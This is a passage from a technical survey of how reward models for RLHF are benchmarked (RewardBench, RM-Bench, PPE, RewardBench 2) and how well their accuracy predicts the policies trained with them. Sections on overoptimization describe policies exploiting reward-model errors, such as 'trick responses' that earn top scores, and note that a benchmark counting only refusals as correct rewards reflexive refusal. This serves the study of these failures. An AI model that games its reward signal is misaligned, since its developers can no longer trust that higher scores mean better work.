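Benchmark designers can avoid much of this noise by choosing pairs in which one response is better for a checkable reason. In the first *RewardBench*, each prompt has one chosen response and one rejected response, and the rejected one may contain a bug or a false statement. The benchmark has 2,985 prompts in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Many of the prompts came from existing language-model tests, such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

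Reward models soon scored highly on RewardBench. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes their scores as close to saturation and says the benchmark favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

RM-Bench, also from 2024, was a response to a weakness in RewardBench, which according to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) seldom exposes reward models that miss small errors or reward a polished style. RM-Bench's hardest pairs set a plain correct answer against a better-presented wrong one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores by difficulty, which show that a model's average can hide a low score on the hard pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 averaged 67.6%, with 88.9% on the easy pairs but only 42.1% on the hard ones, where it preferred the better-presented wrong answer more often than not. The best of the newer Skywork models scored 93.5% on the hard pairs.

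### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) objected in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that artificially damaged responses don't resemble the ones a reward model scores during training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts.

The human-preference set contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena, comparing responses from 20 strong language models in over 121 languages. The accuracy scores exclude ties. Each pair has only one vote, from an untrained visitor, so the noise limit applies in full and scores fall in a narrow range. The best reward model in the original results, Athene-RM-70B, reached 66.6%, and a combination of several language-model judges reached 68.6%.

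Much of that noise cancels out over thousands of votes. When Frick and colleagues ranked the 20 language models using Athene-RM-70B's choices, the rank correlation with the ranking from human votes was 0.93. They also computed a Brier score for these rankings, to catch reward models that are overconfident about which language model people prefer. But RL uses scores for individual responses, so ranking models well doesn't help much if the individual choices are wrong.

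The correctness set uses questions from five existing benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and precise instructions. For each question, one language model generates 32 responses and a program marks each as right or wrong. The researchers discarded most questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct. They then measured three things:

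- Pairwise accuracy is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right response scores higher.
- The area under the ROC curve measures how well the scores separate right from wrong responses across the whole set, after rescaling them within each question.
- The best-of-$K$ curve gives the share of correct picks when the reward model chooses among $K$ responses, for every $K$ from 1 to 32.

Having a reward model choose from a pool of $K$ responses can reveal a fault that pairwise accuracy misses. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct response, but it is also more likely to contain a wrong one that the reward model scores too highly. On the programming questions, many reward models chose worse responses as $K$ grew.

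Athene-RM-70B again led the pairwise results with an average of 69%, but scored 79% on mathematics and only 59% on graduate-level science. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel scored 31% on programming. If it picks the longer response, as its name suggests, the longer program was usually the wrong one.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is Ai2's replacement for the original RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In every domain except ties, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the correct one the highest score.

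| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong responses | Who or what checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors, often small ones | Two language models, which had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program |
| Math | 183 | They reach the wrong answer | A majority vote, then the researchers |
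| Safety | 450 | They comply where the benchmark expects a refusal | A language model with rubrics, then the researchers |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | The researchers checked the method, but not every response |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong where several answers are right | The researchers |

The ties domain tests whether a reward model arbitrarily favours some correct answers over others. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. Every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that gives "red" 4 points, "violet" 3 and "brown" 1 passes both tests. If it gives "red" 9, "violet" 3 and "brown" 2, it passes only the first. During RL, such a model would push the policy towards "red" much harder than away from "brown".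 This is the only domain where the size of the score differences matters.

Checking answers reduces noise, but deciding which answer is correct still takes judgement. One safety prompt asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the benchmark counts only the refusal as correct. Many people would disagree, and Zhang and colleagues found that refusals are a common cause of disagreement among annotators. Each safety item pairs one refusal with three responses that comply, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would get a perfect score in this domain.

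### Published scores and current leaders

The overall score is the plain average of the six domains. These are some of the results that Malik and colleagues published, in percent:

| Model | Average | Focus | Safety | Factuality | Ties | Math | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B (judge) | 82.1 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
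| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 89.8 | 61.9 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 90.3 | 96.4 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 69.9 | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 |

The judges are language models that evaluate responses in writing, while the other two are ordinary reward models that output a score. Precise instructions is the hardest domain and, at 160 prompts, the smallest apart from ties. A score of 66% there has a margin of error of about seven points, so a small lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

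*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the model at the top of this table. That model was still the best ordinary reward model in comparisons from 2026, but judges that follow explicit criteria now score higher. The highest published score appears to be 90.7%, from *Open Rubric System* (2026). In that system, a large language model, Qwen3-235B, lists the differences between two responses, writes criteria that fit them and compares the responses in both orders. The score fell to 86.1% when the system rated responses one at a time. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B as the judge, the system scored 75.1% overall and 26.9% on precise instructions, where guessing gives 25%. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) let a judge choose among checklists, reference answers and programs, and scored 85.0%, or 86.0% with extra material for individual prompts.

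Published averages are not always calculated the same way. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the ties domain, sets aside 500 of the remaining prompts for developing its method, and averages the score over three runs, so its figures shouldn't be ranked with the others.

Reward models with similar scores on one benchmark may score very differently on another. Skill-RM was less than a point ahead of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench 2. On IF-RewardBench, which tests how well a model ranks responses by whether they follow instructions, Skill-RM had an average rank correlation of 0.52 with the correct order and the Skywork model had 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

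### Why scores fell by about 20 points

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench, partly because picking the best of four responses is harder than picking the better of two. By the formula above, a reward model that scores 90% on pairs would score 75% on sets of four of the same difficulty, and one that scores 95% would score 86%. The leading Skywork model's 84.1% corresponds to about 94% on pairs.

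The new material is also harder. Precise instructions alone pulls down INF-ORM's average by seven points, from 83.4% to 76.5%.

Contamination may explain some of the rest. A benchmark is contaminated if its prompts or close copies of them appear in the training data, and developers can produce a similar effect by repeatedly choosing whichever reward model scores best on it. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, and checked for overlap with twenty common tests of language models. They also trained their own reward models, and found that scores on the original RewardBench and RewardBench 2 matched more closely for these than for other developers' models. They suggest that other developers may have tuned their models to the original benchmark, but differences in data and methods between developers could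 also weaken the match. Nobody has separated the effects of contamination, tuning, and these differences.

RewardBench 2's prompts were new at release, but anyone training a reward model since then could have included them in the training data, accidentally or deliberately. PPE's correctness set has had this problem from the start because its questions come from popular public benchmarks. Its human-preference set is easier to protect because Frick and colleagues can draw a new sample of votes from Chatbot Arena if the old one leaks.

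## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better language model?

A bad reward model can ruin a policy, but among reasonably good ones, a few more percentage points of accuracy often make no difference to the policy that reinforcement learning produces. Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N sampling better than it predicts those of reinforcement learning.

To test this, researchers measure the accuracy of several reward models on a fixed set of preference pairs, optimise a copy of the same language model against each one, and compare the results. Each reward model requires a separate training run, which takes a lot of compute. Most experiments cover only six to seventeen reward models, so the correlations between accuracy and language-model performance have wide margins of error. Published correlations range from below zero to 0.87, depending on how the researchers optimised the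 language model, which reward models they compared and who judged the results.

### Best-of-N sampling and PPO

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared the two methods under controlled conditions. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Nobody can write down people's true preferences as a formula, so each reward model took a turn as the judge while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes for it. For each of the 90 combinations, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

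$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{substitute}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{judge}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

$J$ is the average score from the judge and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Of the other two policies, one is optimised against the substitute and the other against the judge itself. If the judge's average score rises from 1 to 5 with direct optimisation and from 1 to 3 with the substitute, the substitute gives half of the possible gain.

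Accuracy on RewardBench's pairs correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.64 for PPO, so it accounts for about 57% of the variation with best-of-N and 41% with PPO. Best-of-N is more predictable because it leaves the policy unchanged.

Real reward models are probably harder to predict than these, because annotators' mistakes aren't random like the label flips. But the PPO runs had no KL penalty, so they optimized against the reward model more aggressively than most real training does.

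Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4o paraphrase increasing shares of the test prompts. As the share rose, accuracy became a steadily worse predictor of the PPO results, but its ability to predict the best-of-N results was less affected. When they split the prompts by subject, accuracy on mathematics had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the gain in mathematics under best-of-N, but only 0.15 under PPO.

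Testing a reward model on the policy's own responses did not clearly predict results better than testing it on other models' responses. For PPO, a test on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave a rank correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.61 for RewardBench's original mixture, a difference within the margin of error. For best-of-N, it gave 0.64, compared with 0.75. The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. Pairs of a very good and a middling response best predicted the PPO results, while pairs of a middling and a poor response worked better for best-of-N. This may be because PPO moves the policy further towards the top of the judge's scale, where the reward model has to tell good responses apart.

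Testing on five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation with the PPO results from 0.64 to 0.67. For a fixed total number of responses, having more responses per prompt was generally better than having more prompts. But ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two. When the researchers simulated noisy annotators and fixed the number of comparisons, extra responses per prompt brought no significant advantage for PPO and a quickly shrinking one for best-of-N.

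Malik and colleagues tested ordinary reward models on a larger scale when they built RewardBench 2. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, on seven tests that included mathematics, programming and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result on the seven tests was 0.87. This was partly due to the choice of language model. The researchers had also tried stronger ones, but these gave so many correct responses that the choice among them revealed little about the reward model. The correlation will probably be weaker for developers whose language model is already strong.

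They then used 17 reward models to train the same SFT model with PPO, and measured the average score on nine tests. The SFT model averaged 54.1 before PPO.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tülu 3 models, with matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
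| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Built from Tülu 3, trained only on Skywork's data | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

The last two columns come from different sets of tests, so they can't be compared. In the first row, a difference of almost 19 points on the benchmark had no visible effect on the trained policy. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the one that scored 68.5 produced a policy that scored 59.8.

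Two features of the experiment may have narrowed the differences between policies. DPO on the same preference data reached 60.3, so all nine policies may have been near the limit of what this model and data could achieve. Malik and colleagues also reported each policy's best checkpoint across a range of training settings. This treats a policy that peaks early and then gets worse the same as one that stays at its peak, so a developer who doesn't test every checkpoint might see larger differences.

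### The choice of reward models

In the same 17 runs, the correlation between the benchmark score and the PPO result depends strongly on which reward models are included. It is 0.72 across all 17, but −0.72 without the three reward models trained on flipped preferences. For the nine in the first row it is −0.26, which, with so few points, is hard to distinguish from no relationship. The correlation for best-of-16 is less sensitive and is still about 0.65 without the three flipped-preference models.

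So an experiment that includes some very poor reward models will tend to show that accuracy matters, while one restricted to good models may not. Developers are normally choosing among good reward models, because they wouldn't seriously consider one that scores below chance.

Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. The top-ranked response became the preferred one, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. DPO on each reward model's pairs produced one policy, for nine in total. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing these policies with each other and with three baselines without this training.

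| Reward model behind the policy | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 1189 |
| None (the starting model) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest (Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters), brought no improvement. The best policy scored 44 points higher than the worst, which on Arena's scale means voters would prefer it about 56% of the time.

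Accuracy on the human-preference part of PPE, Frick and colleagues' own benchmark, had a correlation of 0.77 with these results. Accuracy on RewardBench had a negative correlation, but this doesn't prove RewardBench was useless, because the researchers had picked the nine reward models partly for their high scores on it, which left little variation. The 0.77 is imprecise because it comes from only nine reward models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many metrics on the same nine policies, so some could have correlated strongly by chance.

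PPE also had the advantage that its human-preference pairs, the final votes and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts all came from Chatbot Arena. The training method may have helped too. The preferred response in each DPO pair was the one the reward model scored highest among 16 responses from the starting model, so the policy was learning to imitate best-of-16 sampling. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model.

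Across the nine reward models, agreement with people on how to rank whole language models had almost no correlation with the policies' results.

When Frick and colleagues scored each reward model mainly on its worst categories of prompts instead of its average, the correlation with the outcome rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training. With nine reward models, the increase is far too small to establish this. Nearly every metric showed the same pattern, which is somewhat better evidence, although all of them are based on the same votes.

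A single failed run can also change a correlation. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied generative reward models, which are language models that explain their reasoning before choosing a response. Two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had nearly identical accuracy on three benchmarks (87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, for example). The researchers used each one to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on independent tests and the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

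The models' explanations differed more than their verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro compared each explanation with a reference explanation for the same pair. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with an explanation that didn't match the reference, compared with 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. In the paper's example, a reward model correctly chooses a kind reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but gives the reply's bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on that judgement may learn to write bullet points.

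Lai and colleagues therefore counted a verdict as correct only if its reason also matched the reference explanation. This stricter score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained policies' results, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. RRM-32B's collapse explains much of the contrast. For the six other reward models whose results the paper lists, the correlation is 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Checking the reasons still seems to help, but six reward models are too few to show by how much. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations, so the stricter score partly measures how closely a reward model's reasoning matches Gemini's.

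### Lineage and prompts

Of the reward models in the PPO experiment, the three that scored highest on RewardBench 2 were also the best at choosing among 16 responses. But using them in PPO raised the policy's average score by at most 2.3 points, compared with about 6 for the nine matched reward models. Malik and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to lineage, because these three came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the policy came from Tülu 3.

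The two lineages started from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. In the cleanest comparison, which holds the preference data, learning rate and number of passes constant, two reward models built from Tülu 3 produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3. One built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced a policy that scored 56.4, although the reward model itself scored about ten points higher on the benchmark than the other two. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't close the gap.

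It is unclear why lineage matters so much. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour responses from their own base model, but they didn't test whether this causes the poor PPO results. Other experiments show that a reward model can work despite a mismatch. InternLM2-7B-Reward, which comes from a different family, clearly improved the Llama policy in Frick and colleagues' DPO experiment. It also more than doubled the average score of a small Qwen policy trained with PPO in *Personalized RewardBench*. Because the lineage finding comes from three reward models and one policy, it is better grounds for running a trial than for ruling out a reward model.

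The two reward models trained only on Skywork's preference data also produced worse policies than the matched ones, with scores of 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the prompts in that data and the PPO prompts. A difference in the responses could also be responsible, because the Tülu data contains responses from the Tülu SFT model itself, which are much like the policy's own. Training reward models on both datasets avoided the problem, and their policies scored 59.8 to 60.4.

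Malik and colleagues recommend that developers apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. For best-of-N sampling, they consider the benchmark a reasonable guide for choosing among finished reward models.

The benchmark needs to match the task too. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also trained the Tülu 3 SFT model with 17 reward models, using GRPO and multilingual prompts. Scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in the results. Scores on the paper's own benchmark, which tests cultural awareness, explained more than 60%. A general benchmark can fail to measure the ability a developer wants to train, though the researchers who built the new benchmark also chose the tasks whose results it had to predict.

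### Who judges the policy?

Several experiments report that a less accurate reward model gave a better policy. In most of them, another model decided what "better" meant.

In the best-known study of this question, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained T5 models of three sizes to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They used separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and saved them at different points in training, with accuracies from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. After PPO, the best language models were those trained with moderately accurate reward models. The researchers suggest that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting.

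The judges were three other reward models, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%. They were hardly more accurate than the best reward models in the experiment, so a lower score from them doesn't reliably show that a policy has become worse. The policy may only have stopped sharing the judge's mistakes. Chance also affects which reward model produces the best policy. If twenty reward models were equally useful, the most accurate would produce the best policy only one time in twenty, and the best policy would usually come from a moderately accurate one.

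Chen and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the rewards. For relevance, the most successful reward model gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate one. For factuality, the most successful model's rewards varied less, and for completeness they were lower on average, so no single pattern explains all three results. The researchers list the single dataset, the small language models and the single reward-model architecture as limitations. Their experiment is a reason to doubt that accuracy always helps, but it doesn't show that developers should aim for moderate accuracy.

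*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a similar reversal with newer models. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two short stories. At every size, models that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate than models that gave only a verdict. The researchers then used both kinds for online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new pairs of stories and the reward model labels them. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the less accurate verdict-only models produced the better policy.

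The answer also depends on when training stops. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and reward models of the same size, the policy trained with verdict-only labels peaked at a rating of 961. The one trained with reasoning labels peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning model was rated 542, although that model's accuracy was only 60.0%, compared with 83.2% after further training. The more accurate reasoning model therefore produced the better policy at the peak but the worse one at the end.

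A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave these ratings. It matched the ordering of stories by Reddit votes 79% of the time, but nobody checked its ratings of the policies' stories against human judgments. Like the more successful reward models, it was a verdict-only model trained by supervised fine-tuning, so they may have shared some of its faults. A small follow-up by Raychev and colleagues with a different judge was inconclusive. The reasoning models were also trained differently, through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show that reasoning itself is harmful. Among verdict-only models, larger ones did continue to produce better policies.

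*Personalized RewardBench* also used a language model as the judge, but gave it a list of what each user wanted. Its verdicts matched people's on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but the rejected response in each pair deliberately ignored those wants, which made agreement easier. Across six reward models, the benchmark's rank correlations with policy performance were 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. A sample that small needs a correlation of about 0.89 for statistical significance, yet the paper describes the benchmark as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. The two rival benchmarks had lower correlations, at 0.09 for best-of-16 and 0.03 and 0.14 for PPO, but differences among such figures mean little.

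InternLM2's 1.8-billion-parameter reward model was the least accurate of the six reward models, but it produced the second-best policy under both methods. Two PPO policies scored below the untrained model's average of 0.136. One of them, trained with InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model, scored 0.214 on lifestyle questions but less than 0.01 in the other two domains. The policy model had only half a billion parameters and the researchers used no KL penalty, so unstable training may have affected the ranking as much as the reward models did.

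Human votes avoid relying on a judge that shares the reward model's faults, but they are expensive and record what people like at a glance. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with their human-preference set fell slightly, while those with their correctness set didn't change. Style alone does less to raise scores on tests with checkable answers, which made up much of Malik and colleagues' evaluation, but these tests leave out qualities such as tact that RLHF often aims to improve.

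Some researchers are trying to improve the accuracy measure instead. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained several language models with RLOO, pairing each with 13 reward models and running each combination three times. Versions of accuracy that account for how much an error harms training predicted the results better than standard accuracy. But the paper concludes that evaluating reward models reliably remains an open problem and may require more than adjusting accuracy.

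## Why does reward-model accuracy overstate the gain from training?

Accuracy measures how often a reward model puts the two responses in the right order, across a fixed set of pairs. It doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which matters in reinforcement learning (RL) because a small difference changes the policy very little. It also doesn't account for RL moving the policy towards whatever scores highest, including responses that score highly by mistake.

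### Small score differences

Suppose a policy has three possible responses to a prompt, each with probability 1/3. Their true rewards, meaning their quality as people would judge it, are 0, 0.5 and 1. Two reward models score them as follows:

| | Worst response | Middle response | Best response | Pairs in the right order | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.17 |
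| Reward model A | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| Reward model B | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.20 |

The last column is the *reward variance*, the spread of the scores over the policy's own responses:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The simplest kind of policy has one adjustable number for each response. Policy-gradient training changes that number in proportion to

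$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score for the prompt. For the best response, this comes to 0.0033 with model A and 0.211 with model B, so model B pushes about 63 times harder towards it. Model B also pushes the middle response down harder than the worst one, which is a mistake. Even so, the true reward at first rises 45 times as fast with model B.

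With a KL penalty, longer training wouldn't make up the difference. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the policy that maximises the penalised objective under model A has a true reward of 0.66, up from 0.5 at the start. Under model B, the true reward is almost exactly 1.

Model A does better in best-of-N sampling because that method uses only the order of the scores. If the policy generates three responses and the one with the highest reward-model score is kept, the expected true reward is 0.83 with model A and 0.72 with model B. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, which helps explain why accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than RL results.

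### Three theorems

The same paper contains three theorems about RL. The first gives a minimum training time. For the expected reward to rise by a chosen amount, training must last at least

$$C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}[r_\phi(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start of RL and the average is over the training prompts. The factor $C$ depends on the size of the rise, the KL coefficient, the maximum response length and how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its parameters. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's scores. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

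Earlier work had shown that the gradient is small when reward variance is low. This alone does not rule out fast learning, because the gradient might grow quickly once training begins. The new step in the proof is to show that the higher derivatives are small too, so the policy stays in the flat region for a long time.

The second theorem shows that accuracy doesn't prevent this. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it fast. The inaccurate model scores one very good response far above all the others and ranks nearly all the remaining pairs wrongly. This doesn't imply that accurate reward models are worse, because a more general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy. At nearly every level, some reward models raise the true reward quickly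 and others raise it very slowly.

According to the third theorem, the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose a prompt has two excellent responses, and two reward models each give a high score to a different one and the same low score to everything else. A policy that often produces the first response learns quickly from the reward model that scores it highly. The other reward model gives nearly all of this policy's responses the same score, so the policy learns almost nothing from it. The result is reversed for a policy that often produces the second response. This may partly explain why reward models from a different lineage did poorly in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs.

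All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. The last two also assume a policy with a separate parameter for each response, whereas a language model shares its parameters between responses.

### The experiment

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, provided the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the policy itself rather than from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserved the ranking of responses to each prompt but shrank the differences between their scores. The researchers then put all the reward models on a common overall scale and trained the policy with RLOO.

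| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training on some of the imperfect reward models raised true reward more than training on the true reward, which had lower variance. In longer runs this advantage faded, because true reward levelled off sooner with the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

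The negative correlations for accuracy are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from six reward models, and one of those, the flattened one, was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Among the other five, on-policy accuracy and reward variance give the same ranking, so the experiment can't separate their effects. With six points, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.83 correlation is also wide, from about 0.07 to 0.98.

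The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback's responses had the highest off-policy accuracy of the five trained models, but the published rank correlations imply that it gave the smallest gain of all six after one pass. The model trained on equal shares of both kinds of pair gave the largest gain.

High variance isn't enough either. A second experiment used each of four public reward models to train several small policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score but the highest variance for every policy. Its own scores rose the most, but the true reward did not. The best reward model varied from policy to policy, as the third theorem predicts.

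Both properties are easy to measure before RL begins. The researchers sampled ten responses from the starting policy for each of 500 prompts and scored them. These scores are enough to calculate variance, but measuring on-policy accuracy also requires preference labels for the responses.

### What GRPO's rescaling changes

Reward model A's scores are easy to fix by multiplying them by 50, which gives 24.5, 25 and 25.5, with the same gaps as the true reward. But using one factor for the whole dataset can't help when the scores are well spread on some prompts and flat on others, as with the flattened model. Razin and colleagues add that when variance is low, noise may dominate a gradient estimated from samples, and multiplying the rewards amplifies the noise too. In their preliminary tests, rescaling didn't change the trends.

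GRPO rescales the training signal for each prompt separately, dividing by the standard deviation within each group of responses. In the three-response example, the signal for the best response becomes 1.22 with model A and 1.41 with model B, so the ratio between them falls from 63 to about 1.15. The true reward now rises about 22% faster at first with A than with B, because A ranks the responses correctly.

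The division also enlarges meaningless differences. Suppose four equally good responses score 2.00, 2.01, 2.01 and 2.02. After rescaling, the signal for the top response is 1.41, the same as for model B's best response, although it reflects only 0.01 points of noise. A prompt on which the reward model's scores barely differ therefore has as much influence on training as one on which they differ clearly and for good reason.

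Rescaling also can't create a signal from responses the policy doesn't produce. If all the sampled responses get the same score, there is no difference to enlarge, so a policy that almost never generates the good answer still learns very slowly. Razin and colleagues used GRPO to repeat their comparison of public reward models, but not their test of the flattened model, where dividing by the spread of each prompt's scores should help most.

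### Why the top-scoring response is usually overrated

Larger score differences make the policy learn faster from the reward model's mistakes too. Suppose each score is the response's true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

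A response can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model's error raises its score. For the highest-scoring responses, both are usually true. If quality and error have the same variance, a response that scores 3 has an expected quality of only 1.5.

Such a reward model would rank 75% of random pairs correctly, which is respectable for human preference data. If quality and error each had a variance of 1, best-of-16 sampling would on average select a response with a score of 2.5 and a true quality of 1.25, so half of the apparent gain would be error.

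In this model, true quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. Quality falls only if the errors are worse among the highest scores. Suppose a reward model ranks all responses correctly except for the worst 1%, which use a trick to earn the top score. It is still 98% accurate on random pairs, but best-of-10 sampling picks a trick response about 10% of the time, and best-of-100 does so 63% of the time. In RL, the trick responses score above average from the start, so each update makes them more common.

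### The overoptimization curves

To measure this effect, researchers need to know the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as a "gold" standard in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, 90,000 of them for training. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

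They expressed the amount of optimisation as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The gold score followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

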